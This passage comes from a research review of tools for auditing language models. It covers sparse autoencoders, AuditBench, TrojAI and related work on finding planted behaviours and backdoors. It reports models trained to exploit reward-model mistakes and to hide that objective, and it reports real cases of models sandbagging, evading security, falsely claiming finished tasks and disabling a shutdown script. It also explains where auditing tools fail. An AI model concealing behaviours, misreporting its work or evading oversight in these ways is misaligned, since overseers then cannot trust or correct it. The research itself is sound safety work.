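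He then trained four SAEs that differed in only one setting, three times each with different random seeds. For each of 34 scores, he measured how much of the variation came from that setting and how much came from the seed or the moment of measurement. Only seven scores passed a threshold that pure noise would exceed less than once in a thousand tries. Four of these were basic measures of reconstruction and of how many latents were in use. The other three were the main causal editing score and the larger probing test at two of its settings. Twelve more scores showed weak evidence of a difference.

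This result is weaker evidence against the tests than their failures on synthetic data, because nobody knows the true quality of the four SAEs. If they were about equally good, even a perfect test would fail to separate them. Either way, for most of these tests, a researcher who announces a winner after a single run is probably reporting noise.

Reconstruction error separated SAEs more reliably than anything else Chanin tried. It would be the best measure available if only the fourth requirement mattered, but the synthetic experiments show that it can reveal little about the features. Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP and considers the larger probing test the most reliable of the six. That test is probably stable largely because it uses 113 datasets instead of five. But it is one of the three tests that ignore the decoder, so it needs to be used with at least one other test.

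### SAEs against prompting and simple probes

SAEs are not the only way to detect or produce a concept in a model, and they did poorly against other methods in comparisons from 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the request, and for including the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The detection test measured how well each method could distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't, using AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

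| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

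Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used 144 examples to choose the latent, its score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But that only brought it level with a classifier that counts words and never looks inside the model. Choosing the latent this way didn't help with steering at all. (The linear probe had the opposite profile, excellent at detection and worse than the SAE at steering, so a direction that reveals a concept isn't necessarily one that produces it.)

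The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. This should have favoured SAEs, since each concept supposedly had its own latent. But the descriptions were often shallow, and Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the SAEs' low scores.

Probes beat SAEs elsewhere too. Chanin cites 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that classifiers built on a few SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when labels were scarce or noisy, or when the data changed. SAEs might have been expected to help under these conditions. Google DeepMind also got disappointing results with SAE classifiers around the same time.

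Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the main reply so far in *Steering LLMs?*, where they blame the labels. They relabelled the latents using Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, discarded rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, though still below prompting.

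So SAEs contain some latents that steer well, and bad labels had hidden them. Results were only modestly worse without the filter for effects on the output. This is encouraging, because a latent that merely correlates with a topic wouldn't necessarily produce that topic when someone increases its activation.

The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. AxBench gives every method a concept and measures the best result it can get, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts on which the SAE had succeeded. Someone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept can't assume that it will be among the SAE's 50 best. Jørgensen and Hansen also took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, with its original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might well have done so too.

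Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend using SAEs to steer models in production. They describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model, and think its value is in checking what a latent represents.

### A proof about every rewording

All these scores are averages over ordinary text, but an auditor may have to deal with text written to mislead. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) illustrates this with a request about cultivating a pathogen. The most active latents correspond to the biological sense of "culture". After the request is slightly reworded, they correspond to workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

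Ladner and Althoff propose a formal requirement. Take a sentence and collect the activations that its rewordings produce at some layer, together with all the points in between. Call this set *H*. The SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on *H* if, for every *h* in *H*,

maxᵢ |*h*ᵢ − SAE(*h*)ᵢ| ≤ δ.

No number in the activation may be off by more than δ, whatever the rewording. Since *H* contains infinitely many points, no test can try them all. A verification program can compute an upper limit on the largest error over the whole set, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. The smallest δ that works lies between the two.

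For an existing SAE on GPT-2, both limits grew in later layers. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE at layer 6 with a penalty on its worst error over such a set. This cut the certified upper limit by roughly 90%, and the SAE also became sparser, with about 14 active latents on average.

That is real progress on reconstruction, but the definition doesn't constrain what the latents mean. Suppose we give each number *h*ᵢ two latents, one equal to *h*ᵢ when *h*ᵢ is positive and the other equal to −*h*ᵢ when *h*ᵢ is negative. Subtracting the second from the first gives back *h*ᵢ exactly, so this SAE meets the requirement with δ = 0 for every possible input. But its latents only copy the activations we couldn't interpret. This SAE isn't sparse, but the synthetic experiments showed that adding sparsity doesn't guarantee the right features either.

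Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured whether the same latents stay active. The retrained SAE was guaranteed to keep at least two or three of a sentence's 20 most active latents under every rewording in the set. The true number could be higher, but attacks on the original SAE suggest that it isn't always much higher. On average over GPT-2's layers, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap equivalent to about 11 of the top 20, and having a language model rephrase the sentence left four or five.

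They suspect that the result is partly due to the model. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. When the model's computation changes, a faithful SAE should show different latents, and the certified figure can't distinguish this from a fault in the SAE. A more informative test would count only rewordings that leave the model's output unchanged, although even then the model might reach the same output through a different computation.

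## Which tools find planted behaviours in language models?

An SAE can score well on the standard tests without helping anyone find out what is wrong with a model. To measure directly how much it helps, researchers plant a behaviour in a language model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and see who finds it.

### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic ran such a test with human investigators in 2025. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that imitates people's ratings of answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them. One team at Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate, even an omelette. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented all 52 mistakes as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

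The other five were a check. The team found that the model tended to exploit mistakes it had only read about, including new ones the team introduced during testing. The behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models rate them highly. The team therefore concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it expected a reward model to rate highly. The team also trained the model not to disclose this objective.

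Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three of them had a sample of its training data. After investigating freely, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

The teams tried many methods, including chatting with the model and asking it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the first words of its reply, and the continuation sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the mistakes. A team could then read the full list or ask the model about the subject.

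The fastest win came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the latents that became active, and within 90 minutes found one that led to the documents. Anthropic then found the documents just as well by using the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems misbehaving, so connecting them did not require looking inside the model.

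Anthropic also gives an example in which search fails. Searching the training data with the chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes. However, some of the latents active while the model writes the recipe are about reward model mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is good evidence that an SAE can do something text search can't, but it comes from a follow-up study by people who knew the answer. Someone who didn't know it would have had to pick out those latents from the ones about cooking.

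The game provides little evidence about which tool is best, because only four teams took part and they had different access. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

### Agents that can play more than once

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with a language model agent that could talk to the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to stick to its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. These rates may overstate how well the agent would do on other games, because Anthropic had developed it on this one.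 The agent also failed in some ways that a person wouldn't, such as losing track of where it was in a long investigation.

The advantage of agents is that researchers can run the same agent many times, with and without a tool, and attribute the difference in success to the tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this a prominent way to evaluate interpretability tools and uses a version of it.

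### Fifty-six models and twelve tools

*AuditBench* applies this method on a much larger scale:

1. Choose one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in special circumstances, such as giving nothing but positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.
2. Plant the behaviour in the language model Llama 3.3 70B in one of two ways. The first is to train it on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour. The second is to train it on 40,000 invented documents about a model that has the behaviour.
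3. Train the model against disclosing the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.
4. Give the model to an investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can chat with it and has at most one extra tool.
5. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens, ask it for ten guesses about the behaviour. A language model then decides whether any of them is right.
6. Repeat this 16 times for every model and tool.

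With 12 tools, plus chat alone, this comes to 11,648 investigations.

Three of the black-box tools get text from the target in unusual ways. Text completion makes it continue plain text outside any conversation. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling sets the first words of its reply. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent receives all the results. The remaining black-box tool is a set of existing conversations generated by the auditing framework Petri.

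The white-box tools include sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Another is the logit lens, which shows which words the model favours at an intermediate layer. Two other white-box tools steer the model, one of them with a direction taken from the difference between honest and dishonest answers.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
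|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. White-box tools helped mainly on models trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing disclosure, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the average was about 34% with or without white-box tools. On models with the stronger method, white-box tools lowered the average success rate by three to four percentage points.

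Training against disclosure makes audits harder. The tools averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The winning tool's 58.0% success rate also comes mostly from the easier models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained on documents, and since all four groups are the same size, it must have averaged about 31% on the other two. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce some of them when asked to continue plain text. The model in the 2025 game did this, writing about reward model mistakes in 2.4% of its responses to an empty prompt.

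The groups are hard to compare partly because *AuditBench* didn't make the behaviours equally strong in each, and a stronger behaviour is easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. It planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods, and tuned the training so that the behaviour appeared about equally often. The success of activation oracles and three other white-box tools still varied greatly with the training method, and the methods did not rank consistently across behaviours and tools. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the paper left them out of its main results.

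### When the right evidence doesn't help

Before running the agent, *AuditBench* checked each tool with a test that used fewer resources. It ran the tool on a fixed set of prompts, and a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this test failed to improve the agent's results. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three causes.

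First, agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in the models trained on documents, but agents with the unscaffolded version found them only about 15% of the time. Agents also used prefilling badly, often making the target begin its response with words it would probably have produced anyway.

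A tool can also distract the agent. The Petri conversations came from a standard set of scenarios, many of them about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read summaries of them questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The agent found the model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri. Petri did help with another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 runs instead of 17. Honesty steering was worse, because it often made the target report faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

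The third cause is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than coming up with the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE tool returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described exactly this, but the agents put it down to sycophancy.

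This third cause means part of the gap comes from the check itself. A judge who already knows about the cheating can see that a latent about programming formats is relevant, while the agent has to choose from everything that could be wrong with a model.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar problem with a newer tool that puts activations into words. The tool's descriptions repeated stock material, which the agent reading them mistook for the main signal. As a result, the agent's hypothesis rarely included the target's real misbehaviour.

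### Who is using the tool?

Text completion scored about 35% when the agent wrote its own prompts and 58.0% when a second model wrote them in bulk. Both versions get the same kind of text from the target, so most of the 23-point difference comes from how the agent uses it. A success rate in *AuditBench* therefore depends on both the tool and the agent using it. Similarly, a classifier trained by Cardozo and colleagues could extract information that people didn't see in attribution maps.

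The scaffolded tools may also succeed partly because they produce many samples. The three versions work in different ways but have similar scores, and all of them can produce 100 samples in one call. The 12 tools don't include a scaffolded version of ordinary chat, in which the second model would write 100 plain questions. Comparing the scaffolded tools with that version would show how much text completion or prefilling adds beyond asking more questions.

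The SAE tool's low score in *AuditBench* shows that a fixed list of latents was of little use to the agent, but leaves open whether a more flexible SAE tool would help. In the 2025 game, people chose the model's inputs and then searched the active latents. The tool in *AuditBench* returned a fixed list of latents from 50 general prompts, after automatic filters had removed much of the noise. The agent therefore couldn't check which latents were active while the target was behaving oddly, which is how Anthropic traced the chocolate in the omelette.

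SAEs had one clear success, on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, but in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion. This model was also one of 12 on which the developers had tuned their tools, including the filter for the SAE latents, so the result may slightly overstate how well SAEs work.

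### Ten guesses and no clean models

A run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, and wrong guesses aren't penalised. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right about 40% of the time. Many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and invented citations, are well-known faults of language models, so an agent might guess some of them without investigating. *AuditBench* doesn't report how often that would work, which makes the 35.5% success rate for chat alone hard to interpret. The differences between tools are easier to interpret, because lucky guessing can't explain why the agent found one model's views on regulation in one of 16 runs with chat and 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling.

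The 2025 game was much stricter, because a team had to name the cause and list all 52 behaviours. A real audit is probably somewhere in between. Nine false leads out of ten might be acceptable if somebody has time to check them all, but not if each one delays a release.

The scoring can also be too harsh. Llama 3.3 70B already had faults before the further training, and an agent gets no credit for finding one of them.

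More seriously, every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rate can't measure how often a tool raises a false alarm. Honesty steering, for example, might make every model confess to something. Its confessions would then be worthless, but some would still match a planted behaviour by chance.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models with a hidden behaviour and five matching models without it. They then tried ten attacks, five based on prefilling and five on making the model play a character other than its usual assistant. Each attack brought out the bad behaviour about as often in the clean models as in the others, so an investigator who tested only the flawed models could have wrongly concluded that the attack had uncovered a planted behaviour.

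Kane and colleagues' own method is to train a suspect model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster than a clean one. The method worked on all five pairs. It also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original model they were trained from, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviour. These seven were smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B, and the researchers had kept only models that clearly showed their planted behaviour before the test.

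An auditor can use the method without knowing which prompts trigger a behaviour, but needs a guess about what the behaviour is, so the method is better for confirming suspected behaviours than for discovering unexpected ones. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

### Newer tools

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a more direct approach and train models to describe their own hidden behaviours. They start with about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a different known behaviour. They then train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the copies, so that each copy reports its own behaviour when asked. Finally, they attach the adapter to models that weren't used to train it. With this tool, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best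 tool and 44% with the best white-box tool.

The adapter's lead over black-box tools may have shrunk since then. *AuditBench* later reported a mistake in the training data of many of the models with the stronger training against disclosure, which had taught them to continue past their own reply and invent the user's next message. After these models were retrained and every experiment was repeated, the best black-box tool scored 58.0%. The 53% probably comes from the models before the correction. The adapter's 59% is not closely comparable with the 58.0% because the targets were different, but it is no longer clear that the adapter is ahead.

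The adapter produced a correct description at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models, or 89%. The agent's 59% is much lower, so the agent seems to have the same trouble telling a true report from a false one. Shenoy and colleagues measured false reports for one behaviour, sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about two models that did sandbag and 15.8% of its answers about similar models that didn't. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single report of sandbagging would be right only about 19% of the time. An auditor could do better by asking many times and comparing rates across models, but would need some models known not to sandbag to establish the normal rate.

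Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 game. The replica's answers acknowledged 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter, compared with two without it. But even with the adapter, they never mentioned that the replica was trying to get high scores from reward models, so they would have lost under the original game's rules.

Results for activation oracles have been less encouraging. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucinated and vague answers among the oracles' main faults. The paper's four improvements to training made the oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Karvonen and others that oracles give interpretability agents no clear gains.

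Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without anyone asking a question. One network describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the two train together to make the reconstruction more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents with NLAs did better than comparison methods at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. By contrast, the only team without training data in the 2025 game lost. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the NLA agents' win rate at only 12–15%, four to five times that of the comparison methods, which implies that those methods won about 3% of the time.

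White-box tools also outperformed a black-box agent in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, which compared three of them on models that had become misaligned through further training. NLAs scored well above the black-box agent, activation oracles did slightly better than NLAs on average, and a simpler method that needs no training did best. All three used the difference between a model's activations before and after the further training. The *AuditBench* tools read only the finished model, so they had to separate the planted behaviour from everything else the model had learned. This difference could explain much of the disagreement over whether white-box tools help.

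Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on smaller auditing tasks with known answers, such as whether a misleading hint had caused a model's mistake. All the scores they tracked rose during the first 100 steps of training. After that, the rebuilt activations kept getting more accurate, but some of the scores stopped improving or fell. Their explanation is that a description can help rebuild an activation by repeating the text that produced it, which may leave less room for details an auditor would want. A developer who tracked only the reconstruction error would have kept training past the point where the tool was most useful for some tasks.

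*AuditBench* notes that the gap between having a tool and using it well may narrow as agents become more capable. Its investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model. A stronger one might get much more out of SAEs or oracles, but it might also need them less. Bazzani and Mossing had the small model Qwen3-8B judge when a book was written, or what a writer's native language was. It did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was already much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions could add less.

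## Does success on planted flaws carry over to real ones?

Auditors need tools that find accidental flaws, but success on planted flaws may not carry over to them. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on thousands of examples about one subject, so the behaviour is narrow, the model learns it strongly, and no later training blurs it. An accidental flaw might come from a few bad examples scattered through months of training on other subjects. Planted flaws aren't always easier to find, though. *AuditBench* also trained its models to hide the behaviour, which doesn't usually happen with accidental flaws.

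### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how much a model's activations reveal about its narrow training. They studied 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, all with planted behaviours. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had learned to give bad advice, which made them misbehave more widely, and another six gave hints about a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

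Their method needs a copy of the model from before the planting:

1. Run both copies on 10,000 pieces of random web text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the earlier copy's activations from the later copy's, and average the result over all the texts.
3. Turn this average difference into words, by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model output the token an activation most resembles.
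4. Add the difference to the later copy's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests.

The difference revealed the planted behaviours even though the web text was unrelated to them. Minder and colleagues steered a model that had learned false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. It responded with a method for baking cakes.

They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the model had been trained to do. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required only the general subject, while a grade of 4 required specific details. In the table, one question means one prompt sent to both copies.

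| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

An agent that never spoke to the model did twice as well as one that could ask it 50 questions. White-box tools probably won't have this advantage with real flaws, which are unlikely to leave such traces. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. When they compared the planted models with copies from before the chatbot training, the agent did about as well as before, so the small planted dataset left a stronger trace than the much larger change.

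They suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the trace and measured the effect on the loss. Let *P* be the operation that keeps only the part of an activation lying along the average difference. They replaced the later copy's activation *h*_after with

*P h*_before + (*I* − *P*) *h*_after,

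which restores the earlier copy's value in that one direction and leaves everything else alone. The model got worse at predicting the planted documents. In two of the three models tested, it also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. In the third, the effect on web text was no larger than that of changing other directions.

This suggested mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. Adding one web document for every ten planted ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. But the models also learned the false facts less well, with the worst loss in a small Llama model and milder losses in the other two. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the behaviour.

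These results also make some earlier successes harder to interpret. The three white-box tools in the previous section that beat a black-box agent also compared activations before and after further training, so part of their lead may come from similar traces.

### Six years of looking for trojans

TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, has the longest record of looking for planted flaws. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes the results. In each round, the organisers trained some clean models and some with trojans, and research teams submitted programs that estimated how likely each model was to contain a trojan. The organisers then ran these detectors on models the teams had never seen.

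The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but it works best with a set of reference models and did worse on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the trojan. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially when models were large.

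Detectors often failed to transfer even between similar sets of models. The organisers tested detectors from three rounds of image classifiers (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well on the December models it was built for but poorly on both other sets. Another team had February submissions that also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, so exposure to more kinds of model seems to have helped. Moving from images to text took the teams significant extra work.

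Overfitting to the test set doesn't explain these failures. Teams could submit to the test set repeatedly, but in the February round they did about as well on a further, withheld set. Keeping the answers secret prevented one kind of cheating but didn't make the detectors general. According to Reese and colleagues, many detectors worked well with a new architecture or a new source of training data but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the type of trigger. This is discouraging for detecting natural flaws, because nobody chooses the conditions under which they arise.

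The organisers also tested whether detectors depend on a flaw being strongly learned, and the results differed between rounds. In a question-answering round, the official models reliably gave the attacker's answer. When the organisers ran the same detectors on models whose trojans worked much less often, the typical AUROC fell by less than 0.05. In a later round on language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. But on a small set of 12 models with less reliable trojans, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

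A small detail of how a flaw is planted can matter even more. The organisers trained linear probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a trojan was active. The probes' average AUROC was 0.998 when the trojan's output came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. Training these probes requires examples of the trigger, so they can't discover an unknown trojan. An SAE trained on a model with a trojan gave no clear evidence of a latent for it, but the organisers tried this on only one such model.

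The detectors also flagged clean models. Some of these had learned shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a trojan. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. They count as false positives in a competition to find planted trojans, but a developer looking for accidental flaws would want to know about them. This is some of the best evidence in the report that methods developed on planted flaws can find real ones, though it doesn't show what share they find.

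Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem, despite the perfect scores in one language model round. The triggers in that round were fixed strings of text. A newer attack might use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as its trigger, and there are far too many possible triggers of these kinds to search.

### Secrets that no researcher planted

Another way to make tests more realistic is to use a flaw that a model already has. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses language models from Chinese developers that often deny or distort facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes give the right answer, so they must have the information. The developers deliberately trained the models to censor these subjects, but not to create a benchmark.

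The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which the researchers collected from an uncensored model and checked with another. They tried each tool on two models from the Qwen3 family, and some results matched those on planted behaviours. Text completion, the basis of the best tool in *AuditBench*, was again among the most effective. User sampling, which makes the model write the user's next message, had worked on planted secrets, but here it produced less honest text than simply asking the question. One of the models tended to stop after a few words, and the other finished the user's message and then gave its usual censored answer.

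Training on general examples of honesty, none about China, also worked well. With ten attempts per question, it raised the share of facts the smaller model revealed from 26% to 73%. Casademunt and colleagues looked for SAE latents that revealed hidden facts, but found no evidence that SAEs helped. Most of the latents were closely tied to the words that activated them.

The simplest method caught false answers best. The researchers showed a model its own answer, presented as another model's, and asked whether it was accurate. This did nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes on the activations took less compute to run, and were about as good for one of the two models but worse for the other.

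The text-completion prompt that worked best on the larger model described a censored Chinese AI and then asked for the answer an unbiased AI would give, so whoever wrote it already knew what was wrong. The experiment is good evidence about getting information out of a model when an auditor knows the subject, but weaker evidence about discovering that the model censors anything.

### Flaws found before release

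Companies now use white-box tools on their own models before release. Anthropic first did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and later tried activation oracles, SAE latents and attribution graphs, which trace the internal steps behind a single output, on Claude Opus 4.6. Steering against test awareness exposed misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5, and this result seems to have been replicated on Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical commentary, reports that suppressing similar directions in Opus 4.6 made it more willing to cooperate with misuse and follow harmful instructions from developers.

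The clearest attempt to find unplanted flaws with SAEs was made on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents as the company's most capable model at that time. According to *Section 4b*, from a set of notes on that document, Anthropic monitored the model during training using latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. The researchers regularly sampled transcripts, picked those in which a latent's activity was in the top 1%, grouped them, and kept the ones that showed worrying behaviour.

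This turned up real problems, which according to *White-Box Interpretability* included strategic manipulation and attempts to get around security. In one case the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, while a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

A simpler method might have found much of this. The procedure ended by checking whether the transcript showed worrying behaviour, so a language model that read every transcript could in principle have picked out the same ones. In another episode from testing, the model wrote in its reasoning that its answer shouldn't be too accurate, which a reader could notice without an SAE. A fair comparison would give a reader the same number of transcripts, chosen without the latents, and count the problems found. Using the latents could still turn up more problems, because they can show the reader where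 to look.

The procedure also depends on someone choosing the right concepts. It always picks out the top 1% of transcripts, even if the model has done nothing wrong, so the number it picks out is a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves.

The case for the tools is stronger where the text alone is ambiguous. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that representations of positive emotions inside Mythos Preview made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Someone reading transcripts could notice careless actions but would struggle to identify this cause. Even here, a researcher should first try prompting the model into a cheerful mood.

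Other unplanted flaws hardly seem to need white-box tools. Casademunt and colleagues mention that OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't done, and that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results. Comparing each model's claims with a log of its actions would expose both problems. Google DeepMind's researchers likewise used Gemini's reasoning and changes to the prompt to explain why it had disabled a shutdown script.

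### The dispute over proxy tasks

These cases are relevant to a wider disagreement about proxy tasks. Google DeepMind accepts that a team that optimises too hard for a proxy will exploit its quirks. Its example is a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. DeepMind's remedy is to keep questioning the proxy.

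Critics reply that this doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. TrojAI suggests that one way is to keep changing the test, since each new round exposed detectors that had specialised in the previous one. But this works only for differences the organisers think to introduce.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who are judged on both understanding and results will end up pursuing only results, because a score is easier to see than understanding. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the description may mention things that aren't in the activation, including the thoughts an auditor is looking for.

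Scores are still worth using, because a task with known answers can detect invented thoughts. The harder problem is that researchers can't predict when a tool will stop working without some understanding of why it works.

Nobody can test a tool on models that don't exist yet, so everyone in this dispute uses proxies, but they disagree about which are better. Google DeepMind prefers current models with real problems. It holds models with planted problems to a higher standard, because a researcher can too easily spend months on a quirk of the planting. One reader of the team's post preferred planted problems, arguing that future systems may know when they are being tested and try to hide their aims. The reader's point was that researchers can build these properties into a model, whereas today's everyday problems lack them.

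The reader gave the example of prefilling, which may work now only because models don't check for it. Researchers could train a model to recognise prefilling and test whether the method still works. The result might be the opposite of what tests on ordinary models suggest.

The two sides' views were fairly close. Google DeepMind's side replied that building a model to test one specific prediction is fine, but that exploring such a model freely is unlikely to reveal anything general. The reader agreed about exploration but still thought that people developing methods should rely more on constructed models. This division seems sensible, because a constructed model can show whether a tool works against a particular kind of concealment, but not how common that concealment will be.

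### When should success generalise?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that causal inference, the study of what data can establish about causes, can make these disputes more precise. They consider success on a proxy informative only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

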